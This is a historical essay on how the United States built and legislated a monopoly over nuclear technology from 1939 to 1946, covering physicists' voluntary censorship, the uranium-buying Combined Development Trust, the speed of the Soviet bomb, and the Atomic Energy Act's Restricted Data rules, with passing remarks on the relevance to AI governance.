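# The State Monopoly over Nuclear Technology, Its Costs, and What It Teaches about AI

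## The atomic bomb and wartime secrecy, 1939–1945

From 1946 the United States government held a monopoly over nuclear technology. It owned the bomb materials and the plants that made them, and the law treated nearly all information about them as secret from the moment it existed. A 1954 law let private firms build and run reactors under licence, but the secrecy rule is still in force. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this system both as a model for governing AI and as a warning.

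Congress created the monopoly by statute but modeled much of it on the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. The secrecy began before that project, in 1939, when a few physicists, most of them refugees from Europe, tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, could split uranium nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy each split released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons. If, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. This reaction produces steady heat when controlled and can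 cause an explosion when it is not.

Ordinary uranium will not explode because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The useful form, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 percent. One route to a bomb is enrichment, which separates the two forms. They are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about one percent, so engineers have to exploit that difference repeatedly. One method bends a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet, so that the lighter atoms land in a different place. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, notes that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Another method pushes uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch.

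The other route uses a reactor, in which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in two steps, into plutonium, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Slower neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. The candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, used 400 tons of graphite and more than 50 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, and produced half a watt.

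Both routes therefore needed enormous plants, which took most of the money. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 63 percent of that went to the uranium plants and laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and about 21 percent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the Senate in November 1945 that getting the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb. That difficulty largely explains why a monopoly looked feasible, since a government could guard ore and factories even if the physics became known.

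### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist living in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he heard of fission in January 1939, he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell Fermi, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy, that the subject should stay private. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it might kill you. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down the danger and Szilard by assuming it was real.

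On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission. He promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed on anything. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses the participants' papers to reconstruct what happened next. In March two teams at Columbia found that fission releases neutrons, and they asked *Physical Review* to hold their reports. The French, who had received no cable, published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought this ended the case for secrecy. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

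So on 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, and the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

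Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, needed publications to raise money for nuclear power, and, as far as he could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team also believed, because of a muddled American press release, that the news was already out. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided to publish too. By Szilard's account, Pegram did so partly because Rabi thought the results had leaked when he met a physicist in Illinois who knew them, but Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a pledge of secrecy.

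On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits that paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The American government did not want to censor scientists itself. President Roosevelt had set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had drafted. When Szilard raised secrecy with the committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already begun to do so in February, when he asked *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on why a graphite reactor should work. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. A letter from Einstein, which reached the White House, warned that the paper would be published unless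 something was done to stop it. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that in effect described the plutonium route to a bomb, by predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element.

On 15 June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain. They helped the case of Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who was already writing to journal editors to propose a review system. Editors would send papers that might be sensitive to a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and Breit's subcommittee would judge the ones on uranium. Sensitive papers would go to only a few readers and be published later under their original dates. Weart dates Breit's proposal to about the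 beginning of June, but Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, dates it to April.

Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from print, though no law required this. Circumstances favored Breit's plan more than they had Szilard's. The war had already silenced British, French and German physicists, so most of the journals still open to fission research were American, and France was falling. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such arrangement six months earlier.

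### What the graphite secret was worth

The most famous withheld result was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement, in the spring of 1940, of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross section, an imaginary target area that is larger when absorption is more likely. Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 millibarns (thousandths of a barn, the unit of cross section), small enough for a graphite reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and it stayed secret.

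In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. They put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that the Siemens works could supply in quantity, and measured how far the neutrons spread. That distance, the diffusion length L, gives the absorption cross section:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off instead of being absorbed. A length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns. Bothe burned some of the graphite, attributed 1.7 millibarns to the ash, and assigned the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known theorist, had predicted 3 millibarns. Another German physicist had calculated that a graphite reactor could not multiply neutrons if the figure was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe advised against graphite,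 and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

The usual explanation is that Bothe overlooked boron in his graphite, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million will spoil the material. On this account, withholding the paper with Fermi's number helped keep Germany from building a reactor. Weart thought that publishing the number could have corrected Bothe's mistake and might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist takes a similar view.

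Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different conclusion. Bothe's figure was about 20 percent too high because he used a scattering value that was too low, but the Americans used much the same value. His graphite did contain about seven parts per million of boron. He missed it because much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, which nobody understood until the 1950s. Fermi burned graphite in the same month, was also puzzled to find so little absorption in the ash, and got no better explanation from his supplier. Fermi's secret figure was close to the modern value of 3.15, but probably by accident, because he had used ordinary commercial graphite, which should have given a higher reading. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

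A supply of unusually clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania saved the American reactor. Germany had lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and was short of coke for making steel. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen did measure the boron in April 1941, and an army review of February 1942 mentioned it but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

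The secret therefore probably mattered less than Weart supposed. The Germans would have learned from a published American figure that carbon was suitable for a reactor and that their graphite was impure, but they had evidence of both within a few months anyway. Publication might still have led them to look for purer carbon in 1940, when they had more time. Researchers at Göttingen had already found that carbon made from sugar was nearly free of boron, though a reactor would have needed hundreds of tons of it. German secrecy may also have hurt the German project. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

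### Groves and compartmentalization

In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of civilian scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. It absorbed the uranium committee. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from committee membership, which shut out the people who had raised the alarm. Smyth counts only sixteen projects, worth about $300,000 in all, by November 1941. The effort grew after a British study concluded that some ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September.

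At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. Companies such as the chemical firm DuPont built and ran plants for the government. The government took the land by compulsory purchase, and some residents had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

Scientists on the project often blamed the Army for compartmentalization, the practice of telling each worker only what their task required. Quist shows that the civilians had adopted it first. The NDRC needed the armed services to trust a group of professors with military secrets, and strict rules were a way to earn that trust. The committee's secretary later conceded that the work had not needed such rigid rules, though he thought they had probably made the services more willing to share. Groves inherited the practice and enforced it much more strictly.

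He gave a second reason for it in 1954. If he had told his senior scientists about the whole project, he said, "they would just be frittering from one thing to another." This concern had some merit, since many people in the laboratories could find almost any problem in physics interesting. But he was assuming that the leading scientists were poor judges of what they needed to know, and in at least one case the practice seems to have slowed the project down.

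The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium between a hot and a cold pipe, since before the Army took charge of the bomb project. Groves knew by December 1942 that a pilot plant was running, but the Manhattan Project showed no interest until June 1944. Ross Gunn, who worked on the Navy's effort, asked the project for information and apparently never got any. Szilard testified in December 1945 that the idea reached J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, only because at least two scientists broke the rules, and that Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested what they already knew. The full-scale plant cost under $16 million, a small fraction of what the other enrichment plants cost, and an Army representative told senators that it had shortened the war by a week. Compartmentalization was not the only cause of the delay, since Groves knew about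 the pilot plant and earlier reviews had dismissed the method.

Szilard went further in the same testimony, saying that without compartmentalization Americans would have realised in the autumn of 1940 that a uranium-235 bomb was practical, and would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Americans did realise this late, and they learned it from Britain, where scientists could discuss their work with each other. But Szilard was arguing against secrecy when he testified, and the American effort of 1940 was also short of money and urgency, so the rules may have delayed the bomb less than he thought.

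The evidence of danger is weaker. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate that workers at one Oak Ridge plant learned only through a Los Alamos scientist's chance visit that their uranium solutions could start an accidental chain reaction. But a plant scientist told Quist in 1988 that the staff had known of the hazard and designed for it, and that later measurements showed the original equipment was safe.

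How well the secrecy worked depends on whom it was meant to keep out. Oppenheimer told senators that practically every physicist in the country had guessed what Los Alamos was for, and Soviet spies got inside the project. The German physicists captured by the Allies were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, and Hahn said the Americans must have been "very clever in keeping it secret." But *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out that not all of them joined the conversation in which he said this, and that the German programme shared knowledge badly, so Hahn's surprise is weak evidence of what his colleagues knew.

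Secrecy was better at shielding the project from American politics. Gosling calls it a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves choose sites and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes with little regard for political considerations. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, said in 1950 that such secrecy was essential to keep others from interfering with that kind of command, and that it was possible only in wartime.

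### The Smyth Report and the question of ownership

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a history of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. The Smyth Report covered the basic physics, the committees and the general nature of the plants, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked. Groves warned in a foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

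The report made public some of what the physicists had hidden in 1940, including the finding at Columbia that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than expected, which made it a promising moderator. Smyth praised the scientists' voluntary censorship and hoped that at least some of the withheld papers could now appear, so that their authors would get the credit. But officials now made the decisions about publication that had once belonged to the authors and a committee of their colleagues. Whatever the officials did not release stayed secret.

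By then the argument over peacetime control was more than a year old. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to 1944, when Bohr warned Winston Churchill and then Roosevelt of a postwar arms race. That September, Bush and James Conant, his deputy in the wartime research effort, wrote a memorandum proposing international control. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, appointed a committee that included Bush and Conant to recommend domestic legislation. The government now owned nearly $2 billion worth of plants and research, built under wartime powers. Congress had yet to decide who should run them in peacetime, or whether scientists who had accepted censorship to beat Hitler should remain subject to it.

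## The attempt to control the world's uranium, 1943–1949

To keep other countries from building the bomb, Groves relied on secrecy and also set out to buy as much of the world's uranium as he could. No country could build a bomb without uranium, and in 1943 geologists thought the metal was scarce. Proposals to govern AI by controlling the supply of advanced chips rest on a similar idea.

He first had to find out where the uranium was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff read tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* lists three sources known at the time: the Belgian Congo, Canada, and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, an old mine that had supplied the Curies. Germany held Jáchymov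 until the end of the war.

### The Combined Development Trust

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement creating the Combined Development Trust, a joint body that would buy uranium and thorium abroad. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, another fissionable material. Groves became chairman of the Trust, which reported to the Combined Policy Committee, a group of American, British and Canadian officials that the two leaders had set up under the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943.

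The United States and Britain took on equal obligations under the contracts. The museum reports that the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to keep Congress from noticing the American money. *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, an encyclopedia article, describes a special account outside the usual auditing. Groves wanted to keep the Trust's findings even from Americans "who might be tempted to profit by the information." Moscow learned some of them anyway, because Donald Maclean, First Secretary at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent.

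The most important contract was for ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out the terms in a letter of 26 September 1944 to the American ambassador in London. The mine's owner, Union Minière, would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would help it get the materials to reopen the mine. The two governments also got first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years after that. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but could not use it as a source of energy without American and British agreement. If the two governments used Congolese ore for commercial power, they would let Belgium take part on equitable terms. All three governments agreed to treat the arrangement as a military secret.

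The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records how later deals stood in December 1945. Union Minière's sales company had signed two more contracts, but it wanted a gold clause, which would protect the price if currencies lost value. American law barred the US negotiators from accepting one, so the British share of the price carried the clause and the United States paid a 15 percent premium on its own share. In Travancore, a princely state in India, British negotiators had stopped the mining of monazite, a sand that contains thorium, and secured full control over its export. The United States had an agreement with Brazil over the same mineral. In Portugal, the Trust was trying to get complete control of uranium deposits that Groves thought large enough to support extensive experimental work.

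At the same meeting Groves said the Trust sought exclusive control of raw materials wherever they were. The committee reaffirmed that policy, at least until governments could agree on a wider arrangement, such as international ownership of ore. Groves also wanted to mine the richest deposits quickly, and hoped to exhaust the Congo's within ten years.

The purchases succeeded in supplying the American programme. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 metric tons of uranium materials, 68 percent of them from the Congo. Britain benefited little at first. US State Department records show that the committee assigned the Trust's wartime uranium to American weapons, although British members pointed out that this left their country with no reserve.

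### What the 97 percent measured

Groves reported the Trust's position on 3 December 1945, in a letter to the Combined Policy Committee's chairman. The best-known number in his letter is 97 percent, which later writers, including the museum, have given as the Trust's share of the world's uranium ore. Groves was actually counting the output of countries that already produced uranium. For ore still in the ground he gave much lower figures:

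| What Groves counted | Share held by the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing it | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits suitable for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
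| Thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not stated |

Groves called these figures rough approximations and wrote that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible. But he judged Soviet ore far inferior and thought the Soviets probably could not exploit it unless they disregarded the cost completely. The committee heard that developing such deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique, and that nobody had evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

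The weak point was the assumption about cost. About seven weeks later, in January 1946, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, to build the bomb without sparing any expense. The 97 percent figure applied only if mines had to cover their costs, and Stalin was willing to get uranium from mines that could not.

The survey could also count only the deposits that geologists knew about. In his letter, Groves named China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where someone might yet find uranium. He did not mention Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which turned out to have the richest deposits in Europe. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) describes the Anglo-American effort to monopolise the uranium and thorium of the "free world". The effort could not extend further because Groves could not sign contracts for land that the Red Army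 occupied.

### How the Soviet Union found its ore

The Soviet Union was indeed short of uranium at first. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get uranium for its nuclear project, David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, said in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2018). Miners had worked a deposit at Tiuia-Muiun in Central Asia before the First World War, but according to *Physics Today* the ore went abroad for processing. Other deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were so remote that roads and works would take years to build.

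Captured stocks helped fill the gap. In May 1945 a Soviet mission went to Germany to see what remained of the German project. Two of its physicists, Yulii Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Groves's survey had treated about that amount as the minimum working stock for an atomic energy project. Kurchatov reckoned that the find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons of oxide from an area that was about to pass into the Soviet zone, and Groves had ordered the bombing of a plant north of Berlin because it made uranium metal. The plant's chief expert, Nikolaus Riehl, went to the Soviet Union and helped set up metal production there.

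The Red Army occupied Jáchymov in August 1945, and on 23 November Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman points out that the treaty resembled the Belgian agreement and suggests that Soviet officials may have copied that agreement, since their spies kept them well informed about the Manhattan Project. The treaty's main text referred only to ores containing "radium and other radioactive elements," without naming uranium. Two months later the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped none of his country's uranium would be used for mass destruction. His prime minister cabled him in alarm, because the government had to keep its obligations to Moscow secret.

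Jáchymov alone could not have supplied a bomb project, but in 1946 the Soviets learned how much uranium lay on the German side of the same mountains. Most of the ore for the early Soviet project came from Eastern Europe. According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some capacity in 1951, about five times the Manhattan Project's peak. Around 200,000 of them were mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were mining or prospecting inside the Soviet Union. Many miners were prisoners, and Kirkus Reviews' summary of Holloway's book mentions an appalling health and safety record. At Jáchymov nearly half of the 7,966 employees in 1948 were German prisoners of war.

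Zeman argues that the hunt for ore also helped Stalin decide to bind Czechoslovakia more tightly to Moscow, because for a short time Jáchymov was the only important uranium mine within easy reach of Soviet power. Stalin had other reasons to want control of the country, so it is hard to say how much the uranium influenced him.

### Forecasts and the test of 29 August 1949

Groves told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post that collects such forecasts, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected one in the mid to late 1950s, many scientists in 1952, and some people in 1970. In 1948 Groves still argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to matching the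 Manhattan Project.

Some physicists predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb more accurately. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had both worked on the wartime project, published an estimate of five years, or about 1951. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, they considered each country's motives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium. Groves put much more weight on the Soviet Union's poor ore and backward industry.

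The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. This seemed alarmingly fast to Americans, but Kurchatov had first promised the bomb for 1947. Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, had to write to Stalin to explain the delay.

The American monopoly was also weaker than it looked. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, puts the American stockpile at nine weapons in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who spied for the Soviet Union, had told Moscow how few there were.

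### What espionage, publication and ore each contributed

Fuchs is the main reason people credit the Soviet bomb to spies. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including implosion, the use of conventional explosives to squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. He also reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which can set off a simpler bomb too early and ruin the explosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium yet, so they could not have learned this by experiment. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

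Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years. It adds that, by the best estimates, they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If so, spying brought the test forward by one and a half to just over three years, and Bethe and Seitz's forecast of 1951 was close to when the Soviets might have had a bomb without spies.

Stolen papers were of little use without people who could act on them. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the government did nothing, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Beria suspected a trap. When Kurchatov saw the report in late 1942, he recognised it as the work of very good physicists. He could not tell most colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them do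 the work independently, which must have used up some of the time the spies had saved.

The Soviet physicists had also made much progress on their own, with some help from open publications. A *New York Times* article in 1940 alerted them to the American and German work. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published a paper in a Cambridge journal on calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, though he had wondered whether he should. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich used his paper in 1941 to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure that persuaded the British government to pursue a bomb.

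The most useful disclosure to the Soviet Union was probably the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb worked. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the Soviet bomb a crash programme.

A shortage of ore slowed the Soviet project. A review in the New York Review of Books notes that during the war a graphite reactor like Fermi's would have needed much more uranium than Soviet scientists could get. They started their first one in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. The United States and the Soviet Union each took a little over two and a half years to go from a first reactor to a first bomb, so nearly all of the Soviet lag built up before the reactor ran. War and low priority explain much of that lag, but Kurchatov's estimate that one captured stock of uranium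 saved a year suggests that supply was also a serious constraint. The American seizures in Germany may therefore have delayed the Soviets more directly than the Trust's contracts did. After 1946 the mines in Saxony made it much harder to hold the project back by buying ore elsewhere.

The spies could not supply plutonium or enriched uranium, and Soviet engineers struggled to make both. They had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had produced it sooner, their first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another and needs no implosion. This option makes the estimate of 1951 or 1952 more believable, because Soviet physicists could have built a bomb with enriched uranium even if they had taken years to discover implosion without Fuchs.

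## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

By the time Japan surrendered, the War Department was well along in drafting a bill to keep the Manhattan Project's plants and secrets in government hands. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private attorney, drafted it, working with Stimson's committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October 1945, and President Truman pressed Congress to act quickly, arguing that the forces behind the bomb were "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts."

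### The scientists' revolt

The May-Johnson bill would have given a commission sole custody of the ores, plants, patents and technical information needed to make fissionable material. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have held much of the power, and in some circumstances the president could have appointed military officers to both jobs. According to Gosling, the proposed penalty for security violations was ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves, Bush and Conant testified.

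Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to it. They had put up with military control during the war and expected it to end. In a petition to May's committee, they also argued that the commission would be almost immune from criticism because its own security rules could hide whatever people might criticise.

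Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon protested against the one-day hearing, and Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby. The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported in 1945 that some of them talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The League of Women Voters and a large union federation supported the scientists. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, who had measured graphite with Fermi, told the committee that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

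Senator Arthur Vandenberg meanwhile used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay the bill in the Senate. One of Truman's advisers told him that the bill neglected peaceful research, and Truman withdrew his support.

### From dissemination to control

Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired and Condon advised. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement bill, under which full-time civilian commissioners would control the bomb material and keep the finished weapons. According to Gosling, Groves objected that the security provisions were weak, that the military had too small a role, that civilians should not have custody of weapons, and that more eminent people would serve as commissioners if the job were part-time.

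McMahon's first draft would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only the "related technical information." Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the drafters had trouble separating the two. The physicists had faced the same problem in 1939 and 1940, when they argued over withholding basic measurements that also had military value.

In February 1946 Canada announced that it had detained suspects in a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed the ring when he defected the previous September. Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect atomic information, and Quist writes that the spy news reinforced the worry. An encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, traces how section 10 of the bill changed from "Dissemination of Information"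 to "Control of Information." Helen Gahagan Douglas, a representative from California, defended dissemination, but Congress passed the stricter version.

The new section was not well suited to the spying it was meant to address. Alan Nunn May, the physicist in the Canadian case, had official access to the secrets he passed on, and so did Fuchs, who had not yet been caught. Existing law already made it a crime for people with such access to give secrets away. The new section went much further by covering people who had never held an official secret.

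The military got part of what it wanted. Vandenberg secured an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee, and the Senate approved the bill on 1 June. On 20 July the House passed its own version, which gave a military representative a seat on the commission, by 265 votes to 79. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission and that the House backed down. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*) that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been." Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

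The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that Congress relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge. The scientists did win the argument over who would run the programme. Their success on secrecy is less clear, because they had protested against ten-year sentences and the final law allowed the death penalty.

### What the Act provided

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the programme to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job, which kept out serving military officers. Truman chose David Lilienthal as the first chairman, a lawyer who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer.

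The armed forces kept several ways to influence the AEC. A military officer had to direct its weapons division. The AEC also had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee thought related to military uses, including the control of information about weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

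**Materials and plants.** Only the AEC could legally own a plant able to produce enough fissionable material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Laboratories could own smaller research facilities, but the AEC owned any fissionable material they made and compensated them for it. The AEC could distribute material for research or medical treatment as long as nobody received enough for a weapon. Companies could still run the government's plants as contractors, under frequent inspection.

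The rules for ore were looser. Private owners could mine uranium on their own land, but they needed a licence to sell or ship it. The government reserved the uranium in public lands for itself and could take over private deposits if it paid for them.

The AEC could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The AEC could license civilian uses, but it first had to report on the proposed use to Congress and wait ninety days. It could not license any activity that produced fissionable material as a side effect. Natural-uranium reactors make plutonium, so this rule kept private companies from owning the obvious kind of nuclear power station.

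**Patents.** An ordinary patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention. Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* discusses how this conflicted with secrecy, since everything in a patent would become public once the Patent Office issued it. Congress therefore banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. For other atomic inventions, the AEC could make the owner license them for a reasonable royalty. The House had objected to these rules. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* recounts that Senator Eugene Millikin defended them for ninety minutes when the House and Senate met to settle their differences. He argued that the rules protected secrecy and served the public in a field funded entirely by taxpayers.

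**Penalties.** The heaviest punishments depended on what the offender intended:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing restricted information in order to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Disclosing it in order to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone would use it for either purpose | 10 years and $10,000 |
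| Wilfully making or possessing fissionable material or atomic weapons without permission, with neither intent | 5 years and $10,000 |

Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution for disclosure. The AEC could also ask a court to stop a violation before it happened.

**Oversight.** The AEC had to report to Congress every January and July. It also had to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, "fully and currently informed."

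### Restricted Data

Section 10 created the legal category of Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons," as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the AEC decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. Access required a security clearance, which the AEC granted after the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated a person's "character, associations, and loyalty."

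The same section required the AEC to encourage the spread of scientific information, because science needs a free exchange of ideas and criticism. But it also banned sharing information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

The definition of Restricted Data lists subjects and doesn't mention where the data came from. Suppose that in 1947 a chemist at a small college, who has never worked for the government or spoken to anyone who has, reads the prewar literature on gases and works out on paper a better barrier for enriching uranium. Under the Act, separating fissionable material from other substances counts as producing it, so her calculation is data on the production of fissionable material. If the definition means what it appears to mean, the calculation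 is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down, even though no official has seen it or knows that she exists.

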